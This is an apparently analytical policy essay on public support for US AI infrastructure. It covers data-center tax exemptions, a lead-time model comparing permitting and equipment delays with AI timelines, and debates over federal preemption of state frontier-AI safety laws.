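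Meanwhile, officials had begun to discuss public ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump said that making Americans partners in the companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). A month later Altman reportedly suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). In October Trump told Time magazine that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was vague (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

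Warren had asked whether OpenAI would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. A public stake is one way to do that, but the government would then profit from companies it is supposed to regulate, and might find it harder to let them fail.

### What the federal government granted

The broadest federal help came through a general tax law. Since July 2025, businesses have been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they start using it. A profitable company that spends $1 billion on servers and pays the 21 percent corporate rate can cut that year's tax bill by $210 million, instead of spreading the same saving over about six years. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, cites the law in *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*. The deduction is valuable to AI companies because they buy so much equipment, but other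 businesses, such as trucking companies, can use it too. It mostly postpones tax instead of canceling it.

The same law raised the chip credit from 25 to 35 percent. Congress had not extended the credit to data centers when Warren wrote to Altman in January 2026.

In October 2025 the Energy Department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for the utility AEP to rebuild transmission lines. In November it lent Constellation $1 billion to restart the reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft will buy. The loan probably made the restart cheaper, but it is unlikely to be the reason the reactor is reopening, because Constellation had announced the project 14 months before it got the loan.

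The government has also become a customer of AI companies. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These sums are tiny compared with what the companies spend on data centers.

### State tax exemptions

States have given up much more revenue for data centers specifically. Forty states subsidize them, usually by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). CBPP is a research group that generally favors more public spending. Most of the figures below are 2026 findings from Good Jobs First, a watchdog that tracks business subsidies, which AutoInformed republished.

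| State | Revenue forgone in a year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $2.5 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) | More than seven times the earlier projection |
| Virginia | Nearly $2 billion, state and local (fiscal 2025) | The state's part more than doubled in a year |
| Ohio | $1.6 billion (2025) | Up from $555 million in 2024 |
| Texas | $1.3 billion (fiscal 2026, projected) | Up from $1 billion in fiscal 2025 |

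Legislators often had little idea how much tax exemptions for data centers would cost. Texas officials predicted in 2023 that their exemption would cost about $130 million in 2025, but two years later they put the cost at more than $1 billion, according to AJC's *DATA SURGE* (2026). Fourteen states with exemptions don't publish full annual figures. Illinois stopped reporting its annual revenue loss in fiscal 2023, as the number of exempt projects rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024 (Fortune (2026)). Texas has audited only 20 of its 138 qualifying data centers and found that six had broken the terms of the exemption (Cobler (2026), in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*).

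The best defense of the exemptions is that they aren't really subsidies. Walczak's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy, not on the machines businesses use to make it. A tax on servers raises the cost of running software for the farm, the cereal factory and the supermarket, and the shopper pays a little of each increase, then pays sales tax at the register. Forty-six states either exempt factory machinery automatically or have no sales tax. Only two exempt every data center automatically, and most of the others set conditions such as a minimum investment.

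Walczak also cites a Tax Foundation model of a data center that costs $1 billion and makes $33 million a year in profit. At average rates, it would owe $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year. After that it would owe $9.7 million a year, or 29 percent of its profit, mainly because it has to keep replacing its servers.

Walczak's argument about sales tax is good, and it is a reason to treat the figures for lost revenue with caution. They measure the cost against a tax that most states wouldn't charge a car factory. They may also count revenue from data centers that would have been built elsewhere if the state had taxed them. But the argument would hold equally well even if AI stopped improving. It also doesn't support OpenAI's request for a 35 percent federal credit, which most industries don't get.

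AI timelines don't explain why the exemptions exist, either. Virginia introduced its exemption in 2008, according to webhosting.today (2026), and Walczak says it did so because it was losing projects to North Carolina and other states. When states compete like this, much of the money may only affect which state a data center is built in. The location matters to Virginia but doesn't help the United States in a race with China.

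Many states are now reconsidering their data center subsidies. By CBPP's count, legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict them, and eight states passed such bills. Only Maine repealed its subsidies entirely. Arizona froze its exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*), and the governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' exemptions. Virginia's Democrats couldn't agree on the exemption and ended their regular session without a budget. They eventually kept it but added the first statewide tax on data centers' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

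States have continued to reconsider their tax exemptions for data centers. In July the Texas Senate's finance committee asked whether to end the state's exemption (Davies (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question billions in tax breaks for data centers*). Washington's governor has proposed ending the last exemption in that state, a change that would raise more than $25 million a year (Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*).

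### What public money would add

A company invests when it expects to earn more than it spends. If the company and its customers get nearly all the benefit, it has enough reason to build without public money. The case for a subsidy depends on a market failure, in which the company ignores benefits to other people because nobody pays it for them.

National security is the most plausible example. If an American lead in AI makes the country safer, everyone in it benefits, including people who never buy an AI subscription. But the government should consider how much safer the next data center would make the country, not how much safer AI as a whole makes it. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States already had about five times China's share of AI supercomputing performance, and many data centers do ordinary commercial work. A credit for every AI data center would therefore pay for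 much capacity with no particular connection to security.

Private companies are also spending large sums already. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. Their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, based on figures Fortune reported in October. By then they and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion for future years, according to a Bloomberg count that includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

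A tax credit would subsidize much of this investment even if companies would have made it without the credit. Suppose that half of the $740 billion qualified for a 35 percent credit, and that the credit increased qualifying investment by 10 percent. The government would pay about $142 billion and get $37 billion of extra investment, or nearly $4 for each extra dollar. With a 30 percent increase, it would still pay about $1.50 for each extra dollar.

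The lower response seems more likely in the next few years, because power and equipment such as gas turbines are scarce too. When suppliers can't produce more, a subsidy for buyers mostly raises prices.

Private money has limits. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, spending more than their businesses bring in. Smaller companies have an even harder time, as Lehane argued, and the public might benefit if more than a few companies could build frontier models. But a flat tax credit pays the most to whoever spends the most, so the largest cloud companies would collect much of it. A government that wanted more competition could cap the credit for each company or limit it to newcomers.

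Some of OpenAI's smaller requests pass the test much better. In March Lehane asked the government to pay for models trained on classified data, for jobs such as nuclear work, because no commercial market exists for them. Help for factories that make electrical transformers is also defensible, since transformers are scarce and hospitals, homes and new power plants need them too. IFP's proposal to reward better protection against foreign spies with faster permits is reasonable on the same grounds. All of these would cost far less than a tax credit for every AI data center in the country.

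### Why a company that expects AGI would want help

Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI before January 2029. One could argue that a company that really expected this would need no subsidy, because investors who shared its confidence would be eager to finance it. On this view, a request for public support suggests that the company or its investors doubt the forecast.

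A company can sincerely expect AGI and still want a loan guarantee, because lenders can be cautious even when they believe the forecast. They get only interest if the company succeeds and may lose most of their money if it fails. Suppose OpenAI had a 70 percent chance of reaching AGI on time and would go bankrupt otherwise. Lending to it at 9 percent would be foolish, even though buying its shares could be an excellent bet because they might rise tenfold.

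The reply also shows that a company with a 70 percent chance of enormous success could raise the money by selling shares instead. The existing owners would then give up part of their company, which a guarantee would let them keep.

A stronger reply is that AGI could be worth far more to the world than to the company that builds it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created. Competition among AI companies has been fierce, and Lehane himself wrote that the price of a given level of AI ability was falling about tenfold a year. Falling prices benefit customers but could hurt lenders whose loans are secured by today's chips. If the company that builds AGI also keeps only a small share of its value, private investors could invest too little in it even if they all believed in a short timeline.

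This is a real market failure, and it may eventually justify public money. But private investors paid for many earlier inventions despite the same problem, and an industry that plans to spend $740 billion in a year does not appear short of investment. The argument also applies only to AI that benefits the public. If AGI were likely to cause serious harm that its developers wouldn't pay for, the same reasoning would favor taxing its development or slowing it down.

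## Whether the help can arrive in time

A faster permit or a cheaper loan can affect who builds transformative AI first only if it produces something before the AI arrives. The fifth premise of the argument for government help is that it will, and the companies mostly took this for granted. Testing the premise requires estimating how long it will be until the AI arrives and how long the help will take to produce something.

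### A simple model

Both estimates are uncertain, but a simple model, which neither the companies nor their critics proposed, illustrates how they interact. Suppose that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. Let *m* be the median wait, the number of years until the chance that it has arrived reaches 50 percent. The chance that it still hasn't arrived is then one half after *m* years, one quarter after 2*m* years, and so on. A measure with a lead time of *L* years therefore takes effect before the AI arrives with probability 2^(−*L*/*m*).

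| Lead time | Median wait of 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 87% | 93% |
| 2 years | 50% | 76% | 87% |
| 4 years | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| 10 years | 3% | 25% | 50% |

Short timelines weaken the case for slow projects. Suppose two projects cost the same and would help equally if they were ready in time. A one-year project is worth about 23 times as much as a ten-year one if the median wait is two years, but less than twice as much if the median wait is ten years.

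Short timelines strengthen the case for deciding quickly, but almost entirely for measures that take effect quickly. Delaying a decision by a year adds a year to the lead time, which cuts the probability of being in time by about 29 percent if the median wait is two years and by 7 percent if it is ten. These cuts are relative, so a measure that was already unlikely to arrive in time loses little. With a median wait of two years, a year's delay lowers the probability from 71 to 50 percent for a measure that takes one year, and from about 3 to 2 percent for a power line that takes ten.

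The same is true of reforms that speed projects up. Cutting a four-year project to two years raises its chance of finishing in time by 25 percentage points if the median wait is two years, and by 11 points if it is ten. Cutting a ten-year project to five raises that chance more if the median wait is ten years than if it is two.

The model favors slow measures in one way. It counts a data center as in time even if it opens a week before the AI arrives, although a company would need months to train an AI system there.

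### How long approvals take

A categorical exclusion takes an agency days or weeks, according to Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026). In August 2026, before the new permitting law, agencies had to finish an environmental assessment within one year and a full impact statement within two, or three for an extraordinarily complex project. The median impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, close to the limit, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The median for those finished from 2021 to 2024 was 2.4 years, according to the White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025). The White House's *AI Assessment* gave an average of about four years, possibly because a few reviews take more than ten years, which raises an average but not a median.

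Only about 1 percent of federal environmental reviews are full environmental impact statements, by the White House's count. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends regulation, concluded that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. That may be less true of a gigawatt data center on federal land, which is more likely than most projects to need a full statement.

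Construction follows approval and, by Anthropic's estimate, takes 18 to 24 months for a frontier data center. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that a very large one would need its approvals by 2026 to operate by 2028. A developer who starts a two-year review under the new permitting law and then builds for two years will open around the end of 2030, so by Anthropic's schedule the law came too late for most projects that still need a full review.

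Power lines take much longer. The Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026) cites an Energy Department study of more than thirty lines that developers began after 2005. Getting every permit took about ten years on average, and many lines waited 15 or more. The country completed 322 miles of new high-voltage line in 2024, compared with nearly 4,000 in 2013, according to Americans for Clean Energy Grid's *Fewer New Miles* (2025).

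Work on existing lines is far more common. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) reports a total of 8,700 to 12,500 miles of new, upgraded and rebuilt lines a year from 2016 to 2023, including lower-voltage ones. In September 2026 the department committed $1.9 billion to 31 projects meant to get more power out of existing lines, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Measures like these are much more likely than a new interstate line to help within a few years.

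### How long equipment takes

Gas turbines now have some of the longest waits. In July 2026, GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By late October, it had 122 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved and expected at least 130 by the end of the year (GE Vernova, 2026). The company aims to make 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026), so its orders and reservations equal about five years of production at that rate.

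Its competitors are also busy. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi Power executive put delivery times at five years. Siemens Energy may be somewhat quicker. S&P Global reported that in June the company had no open slots before fiscal 2028, and those for 2029 and 2030 were filling up. Customers were willing to pay extra for faster delivery.

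In Industrial Info's *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that construction, permits and fuel, rather than turbines, hold up many projects. He also said many customers had preferred a 2030 turbine slot to a 2029 one. Strazik has an interest in saying that turbines aren't the constraint, but customers' choice of the later slot is better evidence than his opinion.

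Strazik's remark fits with the five-year wait if his customers ordered early. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Chevron ordered seven turbines about two years before it signed the deal to sell their power to Microsoft. A slow permit may be the last obstacle for a developer that ordered this early, but a two-year permit adds no delay for one that orders today, because the turbine won't arrive until about 2031. Permitting reform can therefore help some gas plants within a short timeline, but mostly those whose owners bought equipment before the reform passed.

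Estimates for transformers vary more. In a mid-2025 Wood Mackenzie survey, the average wait was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid (Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*). pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower figures of over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. One broker told Power Magazine that there was no shortage and he could deliver a unit 12 to 14 months after a customer approved the drawings. He was advertising his own business, but he may be right that utilities overlook unfamiliar suppliers. About two and a half years seems a fair estimate for a large transformer.

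The wait could get longer. In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, Yao and Dvorkin (2026) project that by 2030 the United States will be about 28.5 percent short of transformers, converters and similar equipment if electricity demand grows fast. Copper would run short first, from 2027. The projection is rough because manufacturers keep much of their production data private, so they estimated supply from the availability of raw materials. Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to whoever pays the most, and Tuddenham quotes him asking whether that will be a small utility or a big data center company.

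New factories would help, but they also take years to build. Siemens Energy announced its first American plant for large transformers in early 2024 and expects to start production in early 2027. Chip factories take even longer. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

Large nuclear reactors take the longest. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a license for two new reactors in 2008, and the first began commercial operation in 2023. Developers of smaller reactors hope to be much faster. Even restarting an existing reactor takes time. When Constellation announced in September 2024 that it would reopen one at Three Mile Island, it was aiming for 2028.

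Batteries and small generators can be installed very quickly. In 2017 Tesla finished a 100-megawatt battery in South Australia within 100 days of signing the contract. A battery can supply a data center during the few hours a year when the grid is short of power, though it produces no electricity itself. The trailer-mounted gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center were installed similarly quickly. Anthropic noted that some on-site power can let a data center open early at partial capacity.

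### Sorting the requests

The next table applies the model to these lead times, counting from a decision made now. The lead times are rough, and several are based on a single project.

| Measure | Lead time in years | In time, median wait of 2 years | In time, median wait of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible grid connection, on-site batteries or small generators | 1 | 71% | 93% |
| Data center on a site with power and no long review | 2 | 50% | 87% |
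| New large transformer | 2.5 | 42% | 84% |
| New transformer factory | 3 | 35% | 81% |
| Data center that first needs a two-year review | 4 | 25% | 76% |
| New chip factory | 4.5 | 21% | 73% |
| Gas plant with a newly ordered turbine | 5 | 18% | 71% |
| Long transmission line | 10 | 3% | 50% |
| New large reactor | 15 | Under 1% | 35% |

Several of the companies' requests could take effect within two or three years because they don't depend on factories or long power lines that have yet to be built. Lehane wanted faster connections for large users that can cut their demand, and a fast track for batteries and for new equipment at existing power plants. Anthropic proposed categorical exclusions and moving a critical data center up the grid queue.

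Other requests don't fit a short timeline. Lehane wanted stronger federal powers to approve interstate transmission lines, tax credits for the chip supply chain and more training for electricians, whose apprenticeships usually last four or five years. He thought direct funding could shorten waits for transformers and similar parts "from years to months," but if the money went into new factories, little of it would help before 2030. Expanding an existing factory could be quicker. All of these may be good policies, but someone who expects transformative AI by 2029 should give them low priority.

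Anthropic's report separates measures for a few large training sites by 2028 from a slower national program, and puts new transmission corridors in the slower program.

It is harder to judge whether subsidies and lighter regulation would help in time. Congress can create a tax credit in months, but a company that spends the credit on a gas plant still has to wait for the turbine. A federal law overriding state AI rules could take effect at once, though the ten-year moratorium first proposed in 2025 would have lasted far beyond a two- or three-year timeline.

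### What slow projects are still good for

Electricity will still be useful after transformative AI arrives, because running the models takes a lot of it. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the decisive advantage comes from putting billions of automated scientists to work, and a country that built the first automated scientist but had few data centers might lose to a slower country with many. This is a good reason to start some slow projects now, and it makes China's lead in building power plants more worrying. But it also weakens the second premise, because being first would matter less than being able to run a lot of AI. AI that could transform the economy might also change how quickly people can build power plants, so today's lead times are a poor guide to that period.

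Slow projects can also help before they are finished, since a utility that has committed to a new line may offer a data center a flexible connection until the line opens.

Another reply is that nobody knows when the AI will arrive. Suppose a government thinks a median wait of two years and one of ten are equally likely to be right. A power line that takes ten years to build then has about a 27 percent chance of being ready before the AI, compared with 3 percent if the two-year median is right. But about 94 percent of that 27 percent chance comes from the longer timeline. The line is useful mainly if the short timeline is wrong, so a company that wants it should be arguing that AI might take a long time.

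This insurance is worth having. A government that believed every year that AI was two years away would never start a transmission line that takes ten years to build, and if it kept being wrong, it would reach 2036 without one. The insurance also costs fairly little, because other customers can use the line whatever happens to AI. The Energy Department estimates that bottlenecks in the transmission system added $11 billion to the cost of electricity in 2023.

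### If the chance isn't constant

Few forecasters think transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in every year. One alternative is that the yearly chance starts low and rises steadily as models improve. Squaring the ratio in the formula, to give 2^(−(*L*/*m*)²), has this effect. Another is that the chance is highest now and falls later. This suits people who think companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computing power much beyond 2030, so that current methods will either succeed soon or stall. Taking the square root of the ratio gives a falling chance. With a median wait of two years, the three versions compare as follows:

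| Lead time | Constant chance | Rising chance | Falling chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 71% | 84% | 61% |
| 4 years | 25% | 6% | 38% |
| 10 years | 3% | Almost 0% | 21% |

Quick measures are more likely than slow ones to arrive in time in every version, but the margin varies widely. If the chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year is rising, a four-year project has almost no chance of being in time, and delaying a one-year measure by a year cuts its probability of being in time by 41 percent, compared with 29 percent if the chance is constant. If the chance is falling, slow projects look much better, because if transformative AI doesn't arrive in the next few years, it probably won't arrive for a long time.

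A fixed deadline is the extreme case of a chance that rises over time. Altman's forecast of AGI by January 2029 leaves about 25 months. A government that was certain of that date and expected immediate economic effects would care only about measures that take less than 25 months. A data center that takes two years to build would be ready in time only if construction began this winter.

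## Overriding state AI laws

A federal law overriding state AI laws could take effect the day the president signed it, so it fits a short timeline better than most of what the companies asked for in March 2025. It would help in a race with China only if state laws are slowing American developers down.

Lehane, arguing for OpenAI, warned that a "patchwork" of different state rules could soon bog American companies down. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills in a little over two months. Chinese companies would largely escape these rules, since a state can't easily fine a developer in China. Lehane called this "regulatory arbitrage" and listed it among China's strategic advantages. The argument goes that if the race will be over in a few years, American companies don't have time to learn fifty sets of rules.

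Lehane was right that states would struggle to enforce their laws against Chinese companies. But since August 2023 China has required developers of public chatbots to register them with the government and assess their security, which includes checking for banned political content. He didn't mention these rules, so he didn't show that American companies face the heavier regulatory burden.

The number of bills is also a poor measure of the burden, because a bill has no effect unless it becomes law. Several companies and trade groups cited a similar count from the consulting firm MultiState, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*. Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in all of 2025, and about 11 percent passed, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. That is still over 100 new laws in a year, though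 on subjects as different as deepfakes and consumer protection. Bloomberg Government's op-ed *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) said Congress could eliminate all 781 bills "instantly," but most of them would have failed without federal action.

### What OpenAI offered in return

OpenAI proposed that AI companies voluntarily work with a federal office, perhaps a redesigned US AI Safety Institute (which the Commerce Department has since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). The government would learn about the companies' models and their risks. In return, the companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from some state laws. In an interview in Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said the institute could be the main point of contact between AI companies and the government.

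The exchange has some appeal because federal experts with security clearances can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, which most state agencies can't. But OpenAI didn't say which tests a company would have to accept, or what would happen to a model that failed them. States would lose rules they could enforce in exchange for cooperation on terms that the companies might largely set.

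OpenAI complained about 781 bills, but the relief it described in detail was narrower: an exemption for participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models. Its only example was SB 1047, a California bill that never became law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts that legislators in California, New York and Michigan had moved toward requiring transparency and away from making developers liable for harm, partly because of the controversy over that bill.

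### From a ten-year moratorium to a federal minimum

Republicans in Congress went much further than OpenAI's example. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The bill would have let states keep laws that made AI easier to use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

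In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn, both Republicans, then agreed to shorten it to five years and add exceptions, including one for child safety. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. Even Cruz voted for removal once his compromise had collapsed, so opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests.

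The AI Action Plan, published three weeks later, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some grants. In November President Trump asked Congress to replace state AI rules with a single federal standard, and suggested putting it in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republican leaders left the measure out. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

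In an executive order on December 11, 2025, Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money left over after they have paid for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviews what followed.

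By late November 2026, the task force had not won a court ruling that overrode a state AI law. The clearest change came in Colorado, which in 2024 had passed a broad law on AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC, a privacy group, said the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements."

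Colorado's legislators may have moved faster because of the lawsuits, but they had already postponed the law once before Trump's order, and Polis had voiced doubts about the law when he signed it. The law also had little to do with frontier models. Weakening it may have helped employers and software companies, but it did almost nothing to help the United States in a race to AGI.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement in which it argues that federal law already overrides parts of laws like Colorado's. It relies on implied preemption, the doctrine that a state law gives way when it conflicts with a federal one, even if Congress didn't explicitly override it. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would have the final say, and a policy statement doesn't bind them.

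**The White House framework.** On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to adopt a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It argued that states should not regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. They would also keep control of zoning for data centers. The zoning exception fits poorly with the race argument, since a county that refuses a data center probably delays an AI company more than a state that requires a safety report does.

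**The House bills.** On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but still let them regulate how people use the models. It would also have given developers new federal duties during that time.

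A document from Trahan's office listed some of the laws the draft would override, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The document said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself did not distinguish federalizing from preemption. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake."

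The line between development and use would have been hard to draw. A state could probably have regulated how companies offered chatbots to children. But the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out that if such a law also required companies to retrain their chatbots, a court might have decided that it regulated development.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. They wanted to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations," according to Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. It targets the existing California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Office of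 Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary gives no end date for the preemption. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action.

In September, Senators Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. They had published no text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

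Anthropic also proposed preemption, although its March 2025 submission had not asked for it. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had shown to lawmakers, which would override some state AI laws (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Critics of the draft included Hashim (2026), who argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026)).

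On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption," meaning federal law would set a minimum and states could go beyond it. The same day Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would also let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill would leave room for her state's safeguards. The three published a full draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

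Senator Adam Schiff has proposed a third bill, the MONITOR Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Congress has passed none of them, and any bill that hasn't passed by early January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control the House. State AI laws are still in force after a year and a half of attempts to override them, except where states have changed them.

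### What state laws cost

Supporters of preemption often say that state AI laws are expensive, but good estimates of the cost are hard to find. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse large Democratic states of "pushing costly regulations" that will derail the technology. The best-known estimate of what a patchwork of state laws costs is for privacy laws. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that 50 different state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years. This included indirect losses, such as less effective advertising, as well as compliance costs.

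That figure has little bearing on frontier AI. Privacy laws can apply to any business with a large customer list, so even a small cost per business adds up. In 2019, economists working for California's attorney general estimated that companies would spend up to $55 billion to start complying with the state's privacy law. They assumed costs of $50,000 for a very small firm and $2 million for one with more than 500 employees. They reached $55 billion because they expected the law to cover a large share of California's businesses.

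The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to far fewer companies. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Perhaps a dozen companies qualify. If each spent $20 million a year on each of the three laws, ten times what the privacy study assumed for a large company, the total would be $720 million a year. That is about 0.1 percent of what four of the largest technology companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026.

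All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In California's law, SB 53, a catastrophe means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and the results of risk assessments. The other main requirements differ somewhat:

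| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Other duties | Protection for whistleblowers | Filing ownership details with the state | Independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, filing ownership details |

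A company can satisfy most of these requirements by writing a single framework and reporting every incident within 24 hours, which meets all three deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The leading companies had adopted such frameworks before any state required them. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can enforce.

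Some people who are usually wary of regulation also support these laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The burden of these laws could still grow. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) says that California is still working out how to implement SB 53 and that its choices may influence other governments.

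In a race, delay matters more than cost, and the state laws cause very little delay. SB 53 requires a company to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model, but doesn't require it to get approval or wait for a set period first. The company can write the report while it finishes testing, so this requirement seems unlikely to erase American labs' lead of about seven months. The law took effect in January 2026, and METR's figures for that year show AI abilities growing as fast as ever.

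The patchwork argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's original one. Such laws can cover thousands of employers, banks and software companies, many of them too small to have a legal department, and two states might well define "discrimination" or "high-risk" differently. The argument is also stronger as a warning about the future, since three similar laws could become 30 different ones. These are good reasons for Congress to consider a national standard, but they would be equally good if AGI were 30 years away, and they don't show that any state law is affecting the race now.

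### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a short timeline to argue against the moratorium. He made his case in the New York Times in June 2025, while the Senate was considering the budget bill. He conceded that inconsistent state laws might burden companies and weaken the United States against China. But he thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off." He argued that without a federal plan to replace state laws, a moratorium would only stop the states from acting.

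The lead-time model makes his point more precise. The chance that transformative AI arrives during a moratorium is one minus the chance that it takes longer than the moratorium lasts:

| Length of moratorium | Median wait of 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 65% | 34% | 19% |
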